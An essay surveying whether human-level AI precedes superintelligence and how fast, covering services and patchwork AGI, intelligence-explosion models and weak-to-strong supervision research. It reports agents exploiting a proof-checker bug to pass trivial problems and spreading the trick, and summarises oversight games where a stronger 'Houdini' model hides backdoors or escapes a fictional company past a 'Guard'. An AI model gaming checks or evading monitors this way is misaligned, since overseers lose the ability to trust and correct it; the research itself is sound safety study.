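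How quickly the weak abilities improve also matters. Chess programs took 30 years to get from club amateur in 1967 to world champion in 1997. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the leading models went from scoring below 1% to beating the typical successful player within about six months. If the last weak ability improves that quickly, the human-level stage could fall between two product releases, and the public might never use a human-level system.

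Such a system would probably still exist for a while inside the company. Training raises most abilities gradually, so a copy saved partway through would be near human level in its weakest domains, whether or not anyone tested it. But some weaknesses disappear in one step, as when GPT-6 Astra jumped to a near-perfect score on the same games after a change only to the software around it. If a system lacks something like lasting memory, which many other abilities depend on, adding it could take the system from "not yet general" to nearly superintelligent without any version in between.

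The uneven, or "jagged", capabilities of AI systems refute the idea that a system at about human level on every task must come before superintelligence. No such system has ever existed, and none is likely to, since current models are already far better than people at many tasks. A weaker claim still holds unless AI capabilities make a very large jump: some system will match people at most tasks before any system far exceeds them at nearly all tasks.

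### A catalogue of specialised services

Drexler describes a route to superintelligence on which no single system is ever general. He starts from the tasks AI systems perform for people, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and calls these *services*. A translation service might eventually draw on more history, law and chemistry than any human translator knows, but it would still only translate.

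The range of services becomes comprehensive because one of the services develops new ones. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover parts of it. Each request goes to the tile that fits it best. If a request falls into a gap, it goes to a slower service that trains a new specialist. If that fails, it goes to a still slower service that does AI research to find a suitable design. The research divides into jobs such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network architectures, none of which requires competence at everything. People could then get superhuman work on any task they asked for without anyone having built a superhuman general agent.

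Part of his case is that organisations already work like this. A chemical company does things that no individual could, and it employs separate chemists, accountants and engineers because most of what an accountant knows is of no use to a chemist. He also cites a translation network with thousands of small "expert" components, which came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training without anyone assigning them roles.

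In Drexler's vocabulary, superintelligence would arrive before AGI in this scenario, because he uses "AGI" mainly for a single agent that acts in the world, and he expects broad superhuman services to come before superhuman agents. But he also writes that an integrated, extensible set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He makes the same point about comprehensive AI services (CAIS) on a slide from his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019): "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". The label "general" now applies to the collection of services instead of one system, and the collection still has to become general before it can be superhuman at nearly everything.

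The collection of services might never be at human level, though. Developers could add services that were each superhuman from launch, so the collection would cover a tenth of all tasks, then half, then nearly all, without ever doing any of them only about as well as an ordinary person. This is a counterexample to the claim that human-level performance has to come before superintelligence, but not to the claim that generality does.

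AI has so far developed differently. Language models were broad from early on, and companies adapt them to narrower jobs afterwards, whereas Drexler doubted that applying one system to the full range of human knowledge would be worthwhile. His route remains possible, but the first system to match people at most tasks now looks more likely to be a single model with tools than a collection of specialized systems.

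### General only as a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a less orderly version called *patchwork AGI*. Companies deploy many AI agents, each of which lacks some abilities, and the agents pass work to one another. For example, an agent writing a financial report might send a second agent to find the company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run the analysis. If a network like this could eventually do everything people routinely do, it would be general even though no single agent in it was. AGI would then be what the paper calls a "state of affairs" instead of an entity.

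The reasons to expect this are mostly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so cheaper specialized agents remain in use, and shared communication standards make it easier for them to find and delegate tasks to one another. General ability might build up slowly as the network gains skills, or appear suddenly if someone introduced a better *orchestrator*, the program that divides up the work and assigns it to agents.

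A network of AI agents might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network that grew out of many companies' products has no release date and perhaps no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Even so, they think there may be no clear moment when the change happens.

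A patchwork, like Drexler's services, changes what the label "AGI" applies to, but it doesn't refute the claim that AGI comes first. Bullard notes in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* that definitions of AGI typically assume an individual agent, and she wants them to include collectives. If only a single program could be an AGI, a network might become superhuman at everything without there ever having been an AGI. But the same rule would disqualify the network as an ASI, so the claim would still have no counterexample.

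I would not put much weight on the financial report as an example of what single systems cannot do, because one model with a search tool and the ability to run code can now do all four jobs.

The network might also include people, to do whatever the agents could not. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this arguably makes the idea trivial, since a network with enough human experts can do whatever human experts can. They would still count it as a patchwork AGI or ASI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work, while people did only narrow or physical tasks. An ordinary company that uses AI would not qualify, because people set its objectives.

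### Routes through people

Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence in 1993, and only one was a conventional AI project. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar list that also includes *whole brain emulation*, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program.

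Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than creating it in a machine, because people already have the parts that are hardest to design. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed that human–computer teams should play in chess tournaments. Such teams later lost their edge over chess engines, which is a discouraging precedent for amplification, because a team is more intelligent than its computer only as long as the person contributes something.

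If one of these routes worked, superintelligence could exist without anyone having built an AGI. This refutes the claim that superintelligence requires AGI, but not the claim that *artificial* superintelligence does, because an enhanced person is not an artificial system. Human-level general intelligence would also still have come first, since the person had it before the enhancement.

Brain emulation, by contrast, almost perfectly fits the historical claim that AGI comes before superintelligence. A program that reproduced an ordinary person's thinking would be an AGI, and running it 1,000 times faster would make it a speed superintelligence. The human-level stage could be short if fast computers were already available, but it would be hard to skip.

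The biological routes are probably too slow to affect whether AGI or superintelligence comes first. A child with improved genes would need about 20 years to grow up and start doing research. Vinge thought that a brain link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, but turning a scientist into a superintelligence would take a far more capable link.

### Sweeping effects without generality

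Whether AGI comes before ASI matters less if a system can have enormous effects without being either. A program that was superhuman only at breaking codes might be unable to hold a conversation. But encryption and digital signatures protect bank payments, medical records and software updates, so whoever controlled the program could read or forge many of them.

A much smaller example came in July 2026, when researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate in a US government selection process. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack, which experts had missed in years of review, halved HAWK's key strength, took 60 hours and cost about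 $100,000.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. At a billion billion steps a second, halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 would cut the time for an attack from trillions of years to about 18 seconds, although the steps of a real attack may be slower.

No production system was affected. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme, and argues that the selection process worked as intended. The same work also produced an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that was up to 800 times faster than earlier ones. In late November, Anthropic published another attack, on the mathematics behind two encryption standards. It would need a quantum computer, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports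 that it weakens the standards only slightly.

HAWK is good evidence that AI can make expert-level discoveries in a field where such discoveries could do great damage. It doesn't show that a narrow system can make them, because Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a "general-purpose language model", and its broad training may well have helped. The case does suggest that an AI system can have large effects before everyone agrees that it is an AGI, let alone an ASI.

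A system that was superhuman only at AI research could have even wider effects, because it could build systems that are not narrow. Drexler argues that this ability would come early, because in the usual stories of an AI that improves itself and then seizes power, the AI has to be good at designing AI before it is good at modelling the world or planning a takeover. If he is right, the last system before the first ASI could be a specialist, and the historical claim that AGI comes first would then be false whatever the systems were called. In practice, the specialist would probably build and test weaker general systems along the way, as human researchers do.

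### Whether long plans need breadth

The usual reply is that an AI needs a broad range of skills to do anything dangerous over a long period. A code-breaking program can't decide whose messages are worth reading, bribe an official or move stolen money. Once a bank noticed the thefts, it could change its software, call the police or go back to paper, and a program that could only break codes couldn't respond. A plan that runs for years meets many such obstacles, and lacking one skill can be enough to stop it.

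This is a convincing reason to think that a narrow system could not take over the world by itself, but it is much less reassuring about people who use one. A government or criminal gang already has goals, money and staff, and may lack only the ability to break the code. Some kinds of harm also don't need a long plan. For example, forged software updates could shut down hospitals in an afternoon, before anyone had time to adapt.

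In the work on HAWK and AES, Claude likewise did most of the mathematics, while people pushed for an ambitious result, chose the target and judged when the work was finished. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the prompts that the researchers published. The person prompting Claude complained that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", refused to let Claude switch to other targets, and kept asking for something worth publishing. People also had to check the output, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one result was correct (The Hacker News, 2026).

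## Whether AGI leads to superintelligence, and how fast

The definition of AGI does not imply that it will lead to superintelligence. A system at the median human level on every cognitive task would still be worse than experts at each one, and it could stay at that level forever and remain an AGI. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is much smaller under Aguirre's definition, which requires AGI to perform at the level of top experts. People have had general intelligence for perhaps 300,000 years without producing a superintelligence.

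The harder question is whether building an AGI would cause an ASI to follow, and how soon.

### Good's argument

Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than they can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

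Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman at everything, so it does not cover the step from AGI to ASI. An AGI that only matched the median person could not begin the process, because the median person cannot design an AI system. This limit matters less for real systems, since the first AGI will probably be far better than the median person at programming and mathematics.

Good's "unquestionably" is also too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the last, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

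The computer scientist Toby Walsh, who made a sceptical case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), asks why the human level should be a special threshold. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that an AGI might have unprecedented opportunities for rapid development. A simpler answer is that people do most AI research now, so a system as good as they are would add to the workforce that improves AI. By that reasoning, the threshold that matters is the ability of a good AI researcher, which is well above the median person's.

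### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His version has three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a system of at least human-level intelligence.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

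It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds "absent defeaters" to every premise to exclude wars, disasters and decisions not to build such systems.

He supports premise 1 partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. As of late 2026, this premise is either true or fairly close to true, depending on the definition.

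Premise 2 depends on how engineers reach human level. Chalmers thinks they will probably use an *extendible* method, one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because parents cannot have a cleverer child by trying harder. Training neural networks has been extendible so far, because more computing power and better data have kept producing better models. Copying a human brain exactly might not be extendible, because engineers could run the copy faster but might not know how to make it think better.

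Premise 3 needs the much stronger assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis*. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent is also at least 10% better at designing successors, the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. If the thesis is false, they can shrink, as in the invented series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%.

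### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, raises five main objections to these growth assumptions in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among critics who think arguments for the singularity hypothesis rest on poorly supported premises about rapidly accelerating growth.

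He first argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating over a long period, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. In 1960 three researchers fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), they calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, and the date passed with roughly eight billion people alive. But the curve had fitted the earlier data well, and AI progress could still pass the level of ASI even if it accelerated for only a few years before slowing.

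Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 much more easily than a country could train that many people. They estimate that a little over a year of growth in effective compute would make this possible at the same cost, but that figure includes growth in spending. Counting only better hardware and algorithms, it would take about two years, which is still very fast compared with half a century.

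His third objection, probably the strongest of the five, is that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, however fast everything else improves. This is Amdahl's law applied to AI research. The fourth is that physical resources such as energy and chips will run short. Computing is still far from its ultimate physical limits, but the objection requires only that a practical limit stop progress before AI++ is built.

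The fifth is that performance often rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds at most a roughly constant number of Elo points, so exponential growth in computing power produces at most roughly linear growth in the rating. This is true, but its implications are unclear, because rating scales are conventions and a constant gain in some test score might double an AI's usefulness to researchers or hardly change it. The growth assumptions are about the effect on research, which a chess rating does not measure.

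Thorstad is right that Chalmers did not establish the proportionality thesis, but he does not show that the thesis is false for AI. Both wrote before there was much data on AI doing AI research.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Chalmers's argument leaves open how AI would become AI+. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could run at the same time and speed one another up.

**Scaling** means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates from the past decade or so: computing power per dollar (1.5), spending on hardware (2.5) and the efficiency of algorithms (3). The product is

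1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. If that continued for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

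These figures measure effective compute, and nobody knows how much a given increase in it will raise intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think capabilities could grow as fast as effective compute, or only by a constant amount for each tenfold increase, or at any rate in between. A ten-billion-fold increase might therefore improve capabilities by only ten modest steps, or it might transform them completely.

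**New paradigms** are changes in how AI works, which might mean a completely different architecture or kind of hardware. Genewein and colleagues distinguish them from extensions of current methods, such as letting a model keep learning after its release, and expect AGI itself to need some of those extensions. A paradigm shift is almost impossible to forecast, and researchers would be most likely to look for one if current methods stopped improving.

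**Groups of agents** could collectively become an ASI, for example as a fully automated company or a market in which AI systems trade services. Researchers understand little about how such groups behave as they grow.

**Recursive self-improvement** is closest to Good's idea, but it does not require a machine to rewrite its own code. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it to human evolution. First, AI can improve the designs of AI systems, as genes changed the human brain. Second, it can produce data that trains the next model, much as people learn from books. AlphaZero did this by learning from its own games. Third, groups of AI systems can specialise and use the time this saves to support a larger group with more specialists.

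### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues also list seven possible frictions, each with something that might offset it:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human-made data grows too slowly | Simulations, AI-generated data and learning from interaction |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep up | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
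| Limits of current methods | Large pretrained networks may not be enough even for AGI | Added components or a new paradigm |
| Harder research | Later discoveries take more effort and larger experiments | More and better artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Large groups of systems, or learning from raw experience |
| Evaluation | There is no good way to score general ability above the human level | AI help with writing and marking tests |
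| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation may lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

Most of these obstacles could slow AI down at any level, but evaluation gets harder around the point where AGI turns into ASI. Testers can usually tell a good answer from a bad one while a system is weaker than they are, but once it is stronger, they may end up training it to produce answers that only look good.

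Genewein and colleagues describe a small example in which researchers asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that rewarded results like these would produce systems that were better at fooling the checker but no better at mathematics.

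### The feedback loop in numbers

The argument over recursive self-improvement is largely about whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, presents a simple model of this. The model keeps computing hardware fixed and assumes that AI has taken over AI research, so all further progress comes from better software.

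Let *A* be the level of software and *R* the total research effort so far. In a simple version of the model, software improves as a power of that effort:

*A* = *Rʳ*

If *r* is 1.5, doubling all the research ever done multiplies *A* by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Better software also lets the same computers do more research, so effort accumulates in proportion to *A*:

*dR*/*dt* = *cA*

Here *c* is a constant. Combining the two equations gives the growth rate of software:

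(*dA*/*dt*) / *A* = *rc* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as *A* rises. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows down. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
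|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 3 weeks | 2 years |

Growth starts out much the same in every row. With *r* at 1.5, the second doubling takes 4.8 months instead of six, a change that noisy data could easily hide. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* points out that the standard model does not show how early an observer could tell such acceleration from steady exponential growth.

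### Estimates of *r*

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values, between 1.2 and 1.9, are all above 1, but the 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals extend below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with progress that fades out.

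Using averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make software progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months and improve software 512-fold, compared with about 14-fold over the same period at the current pace.

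If the calculation continues, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast, and they treat it as a sign that the model breaks down. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, but the model does not show at what point. The 17-month figure therefore depends on the assumption that *r* stays above 1 for at least that long.

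Another reason to treat the figure with caution is the estimate of *λ*, a separate number in their version of the model for the effect of having more researchers at once. The average estimate is 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. But Chan and colleagues also say that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work, which would put *λ* below 1. With *λ* at exactly 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

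Other errors could make the estimates of *r* too high or too low. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains credited to research may have come from larger computers, in which case the true *r* would be lower. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true *r* could also be higher.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and cannot make them again. The paper's own model gives a similar threshold for an intelligence explosion.

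### More AGIs or better ones

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When *A* measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of artificial researchers whose intelligence stays the same. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) makes a related distinction between a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources, and an intelligence explosion.

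A successful feedback loop might produce only an enormous number of fast AGIs. Whether they would amount to an ASI depends on how well numbers and speed can replace better thinking. Ord regards the efficiency model as something like a lower limit, since the artificial researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the model to cover gains in intelligence by assuming that these gains are worth a proportionate number of extra researchers. They admit that this assumption is questionable and may undervalue these gains, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

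The gains might also be limited to a few kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a *narrow* acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. This is plausible because algorithms are easy to test. The resulting system might not be an ASI, because it could be superhuman at AI research, mathematics and programming but still mediocre at running a hospital.

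An acceleration could also be brief. If AI can improve only one of two training stages that use equal resources, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of two. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage too.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The most common objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need computers for experiments. If a company has a million artificial researchers but no additional hardware, most of them may be left waiting to run theirs.

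Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether computing and labour can easily replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more computing per employee. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, the price should have made little difference to how much they used.

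The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing. An explosion remains possible if the elasticity is above 1, but becomes implausible below 1 because computing holds progress back. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an estimate of 2.58. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

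The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. There are also only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training, and they say their second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Chan and colleagues also consider the question unsettled, noting that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and that AI might find better ways to do it.

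### How short a generation can get

Time could be a bottleneck even with unlimited computers. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined machines that doubled the speed of computers in two years. The faster machines would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the total would never exceed four years.

Ord shows that this kind of infinite growth is possible only if the generation time, the time from one improved system to the next, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it has a fixed minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. The largest training runs can now take three months or more. At that rate, however capable its AI researchers were, a company training one generation after another could complete about four a year.

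Developers can partly get around this by improving a model after its initial training or by making training more efficient. Ord's result also does not rule out very fast growth, since four generations a year could still produce an ASI within a year or two if each were much better than the last. But the result does mean that a literal "singularity", with infinite progress at a definite date, is a poor guide to what would happen.

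### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the step from ordinary human intelligence to genius is tiny, though people tend to picture a village idiot and Einstein near opposite ends of the scale. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he says, the two men would be almost at the same point, because their brains have the same design. A steadily improving AI might therefore take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein's almost immediately.

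In some games, however, AI crossed the range of human skill slowly. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. The tasks in which AI crossed the range within a few years were mostly easy or narrow, such as arithmetic. She concluded that general AI would probably also take some time to get from the least skilled work to AI research.

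One reply is that this range mixes talent with training. A grandmaster differs from a beginner mainly in having studied chess for decades, so the distance between them is weak evidence of the distance between an average mind and an exceptional one. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's claim about brains, but it is less useful for forecasts, because an AI has to do the work of trained people and so must also cover the distance that training creates.

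Grace also suggested that general AI might improve faster than chess engines. She roughly estimated that doubling a chess program's computing power added 30 to 60 Elo points, while doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300. She acknowledges that the second figure depends on weak correlations.

More recent evidence suggests that AI can move through the range of human ability faster than it did in chess, at least in some fields. In mathematics, AI took about three and a half years to go from GPT-4's mediocre score on the ten-domain test to the Navier–Stokes proof, compared with four decades in chess. But long-term memory storage did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so AI can advance quickly in one field when it has hardly begun to in another.

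### Signs of acceleration in 2026

If recursive self-improvement has started, it should show up first inside the AI companies. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

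Those numbers measure how much work AI does, not how fast research moves. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

Google DeepMind's experience seems to support this. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

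A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile but do not strictly contradict each other. If AI research is getting harder, AI might be helping just enough to keep progress from slowing, but not enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

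OpenAI's data point more clearly to acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published in November, gives the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

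This is the best evidence so far that something has changed, but the cause could be AI's own research, a few good human ideas or a much larger investment in training. It is also unknown how much a given drop in loss increases a model's intelligence. OpenAI wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate directly whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself, using Epoch AI's benchmark index to measure AI's abilities. They calculated that progress would accelerate without more staff or computing power if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at 9%. By that estimate, the loop was too weak in September 2026 but appeared to be getting stronger. The 9% is based partly on engineers' own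 reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be quite inaccurate.

### Forecasts of the interval

Experts used to expect a fairly long gap. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate for 30 years was 60%. Both surveys came before the leading companies had handed much of their research to AI.

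People who model the feedback loop tend to expect a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would squeeze more than ten years into the same period. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence in roughly a year, though a superhuman programmer is a higher starting point than a median-level AGI.

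Knowing how fast AI is improving would not be enough to predict the time between AGI and ASI, because nobody knows how far apart they are. On the current trend, effective compute grows tenfold each year. Without any acceleration, a gap of three tenfold increases would take three years to close, and a gap of ten would take a decade.

The surveys also set a lower bar for superintelligence than Genewein and colleagues do. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in *most* professions. The start of the interval between AGI and superintelligence is just as uncertain. If AGI means matching the median person on most tasks, the interval may already have begun, and a two-year interval would end in 2028.

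## What the gap changes for safety, law and planning

People supervising an AGI can check its work against their own, but they may have nothing to check an ASI's work against. If ASI arrives within months of AGI, they will also have little time to find another way to supervise it. Most arguments for taking the gap seriously start from one of these two problems.

### Supervising a stronger model

Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker that confirmed the Navier–Stokes result. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of complicated code, its users could run the program but might not be able to tell whether it also did something they hadn't asked for.

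This is a problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give more answers like the highly rated ones, even when the ratings are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a supervisor that is often wrong. No superhuman general models existed at the time, so they used an ordinary large model as the student and a much smaller one in place of the human supervisor.

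They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model, from the GPT-4 family, on those labels. Finally they trained the large model on correct answers instead, to find its ceiling. The measure of success was the share of the gap that weak supervision recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

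If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would also get 60% and close none of the gap.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. The share rose to nearly 80% when training encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers where they contradicted the labels.

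Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to real supervision, where the student usually recovered only about 10%. In chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the student got stronger relative to its supervisor. A chain of intermediate models helped in chess but not with predicting preferences.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment is easier than the real problem. The strong model had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman work. A future model will also know a lot about how people think, so it may learn to say what its supervisors would say instead of what is true. The confidence method also encourages the strong model to overrule its supervisor, which is good only if the model's own inclinations are good. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong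 Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect that too much training on weak labels makes the strong model learn their errors.

Supervisors can also use AI themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people working with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone. This is encouraging for overseeing systems near human level, but the assistant in the study was well below that level.

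### Oversight as a contest

The strong model in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied models that did. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard", which is usually the weaker model. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed across such a gap.

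| Game | The Guard's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue for three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company in five simulated months | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

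The estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In an invented example, the Guard would have a 600-point advantage in the game against an equally capable Houdini, but the Houdini it faces is 1,000 points more capable. The Guard is then 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into five steps of 200 points puts every Guard 400 points ahead. Each step then succeeds 91% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 62% of the time.

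Without that initial advantage, the chain lowers the success rate, from about 0.3% for one direct attempt to 0.08% for five steps. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding forms of supervision that favour the supervisor. The results from three of the four games were somewhat encouraging, because extra ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, it helped Houdinis more, but only because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because those backdoors were harder to spot.

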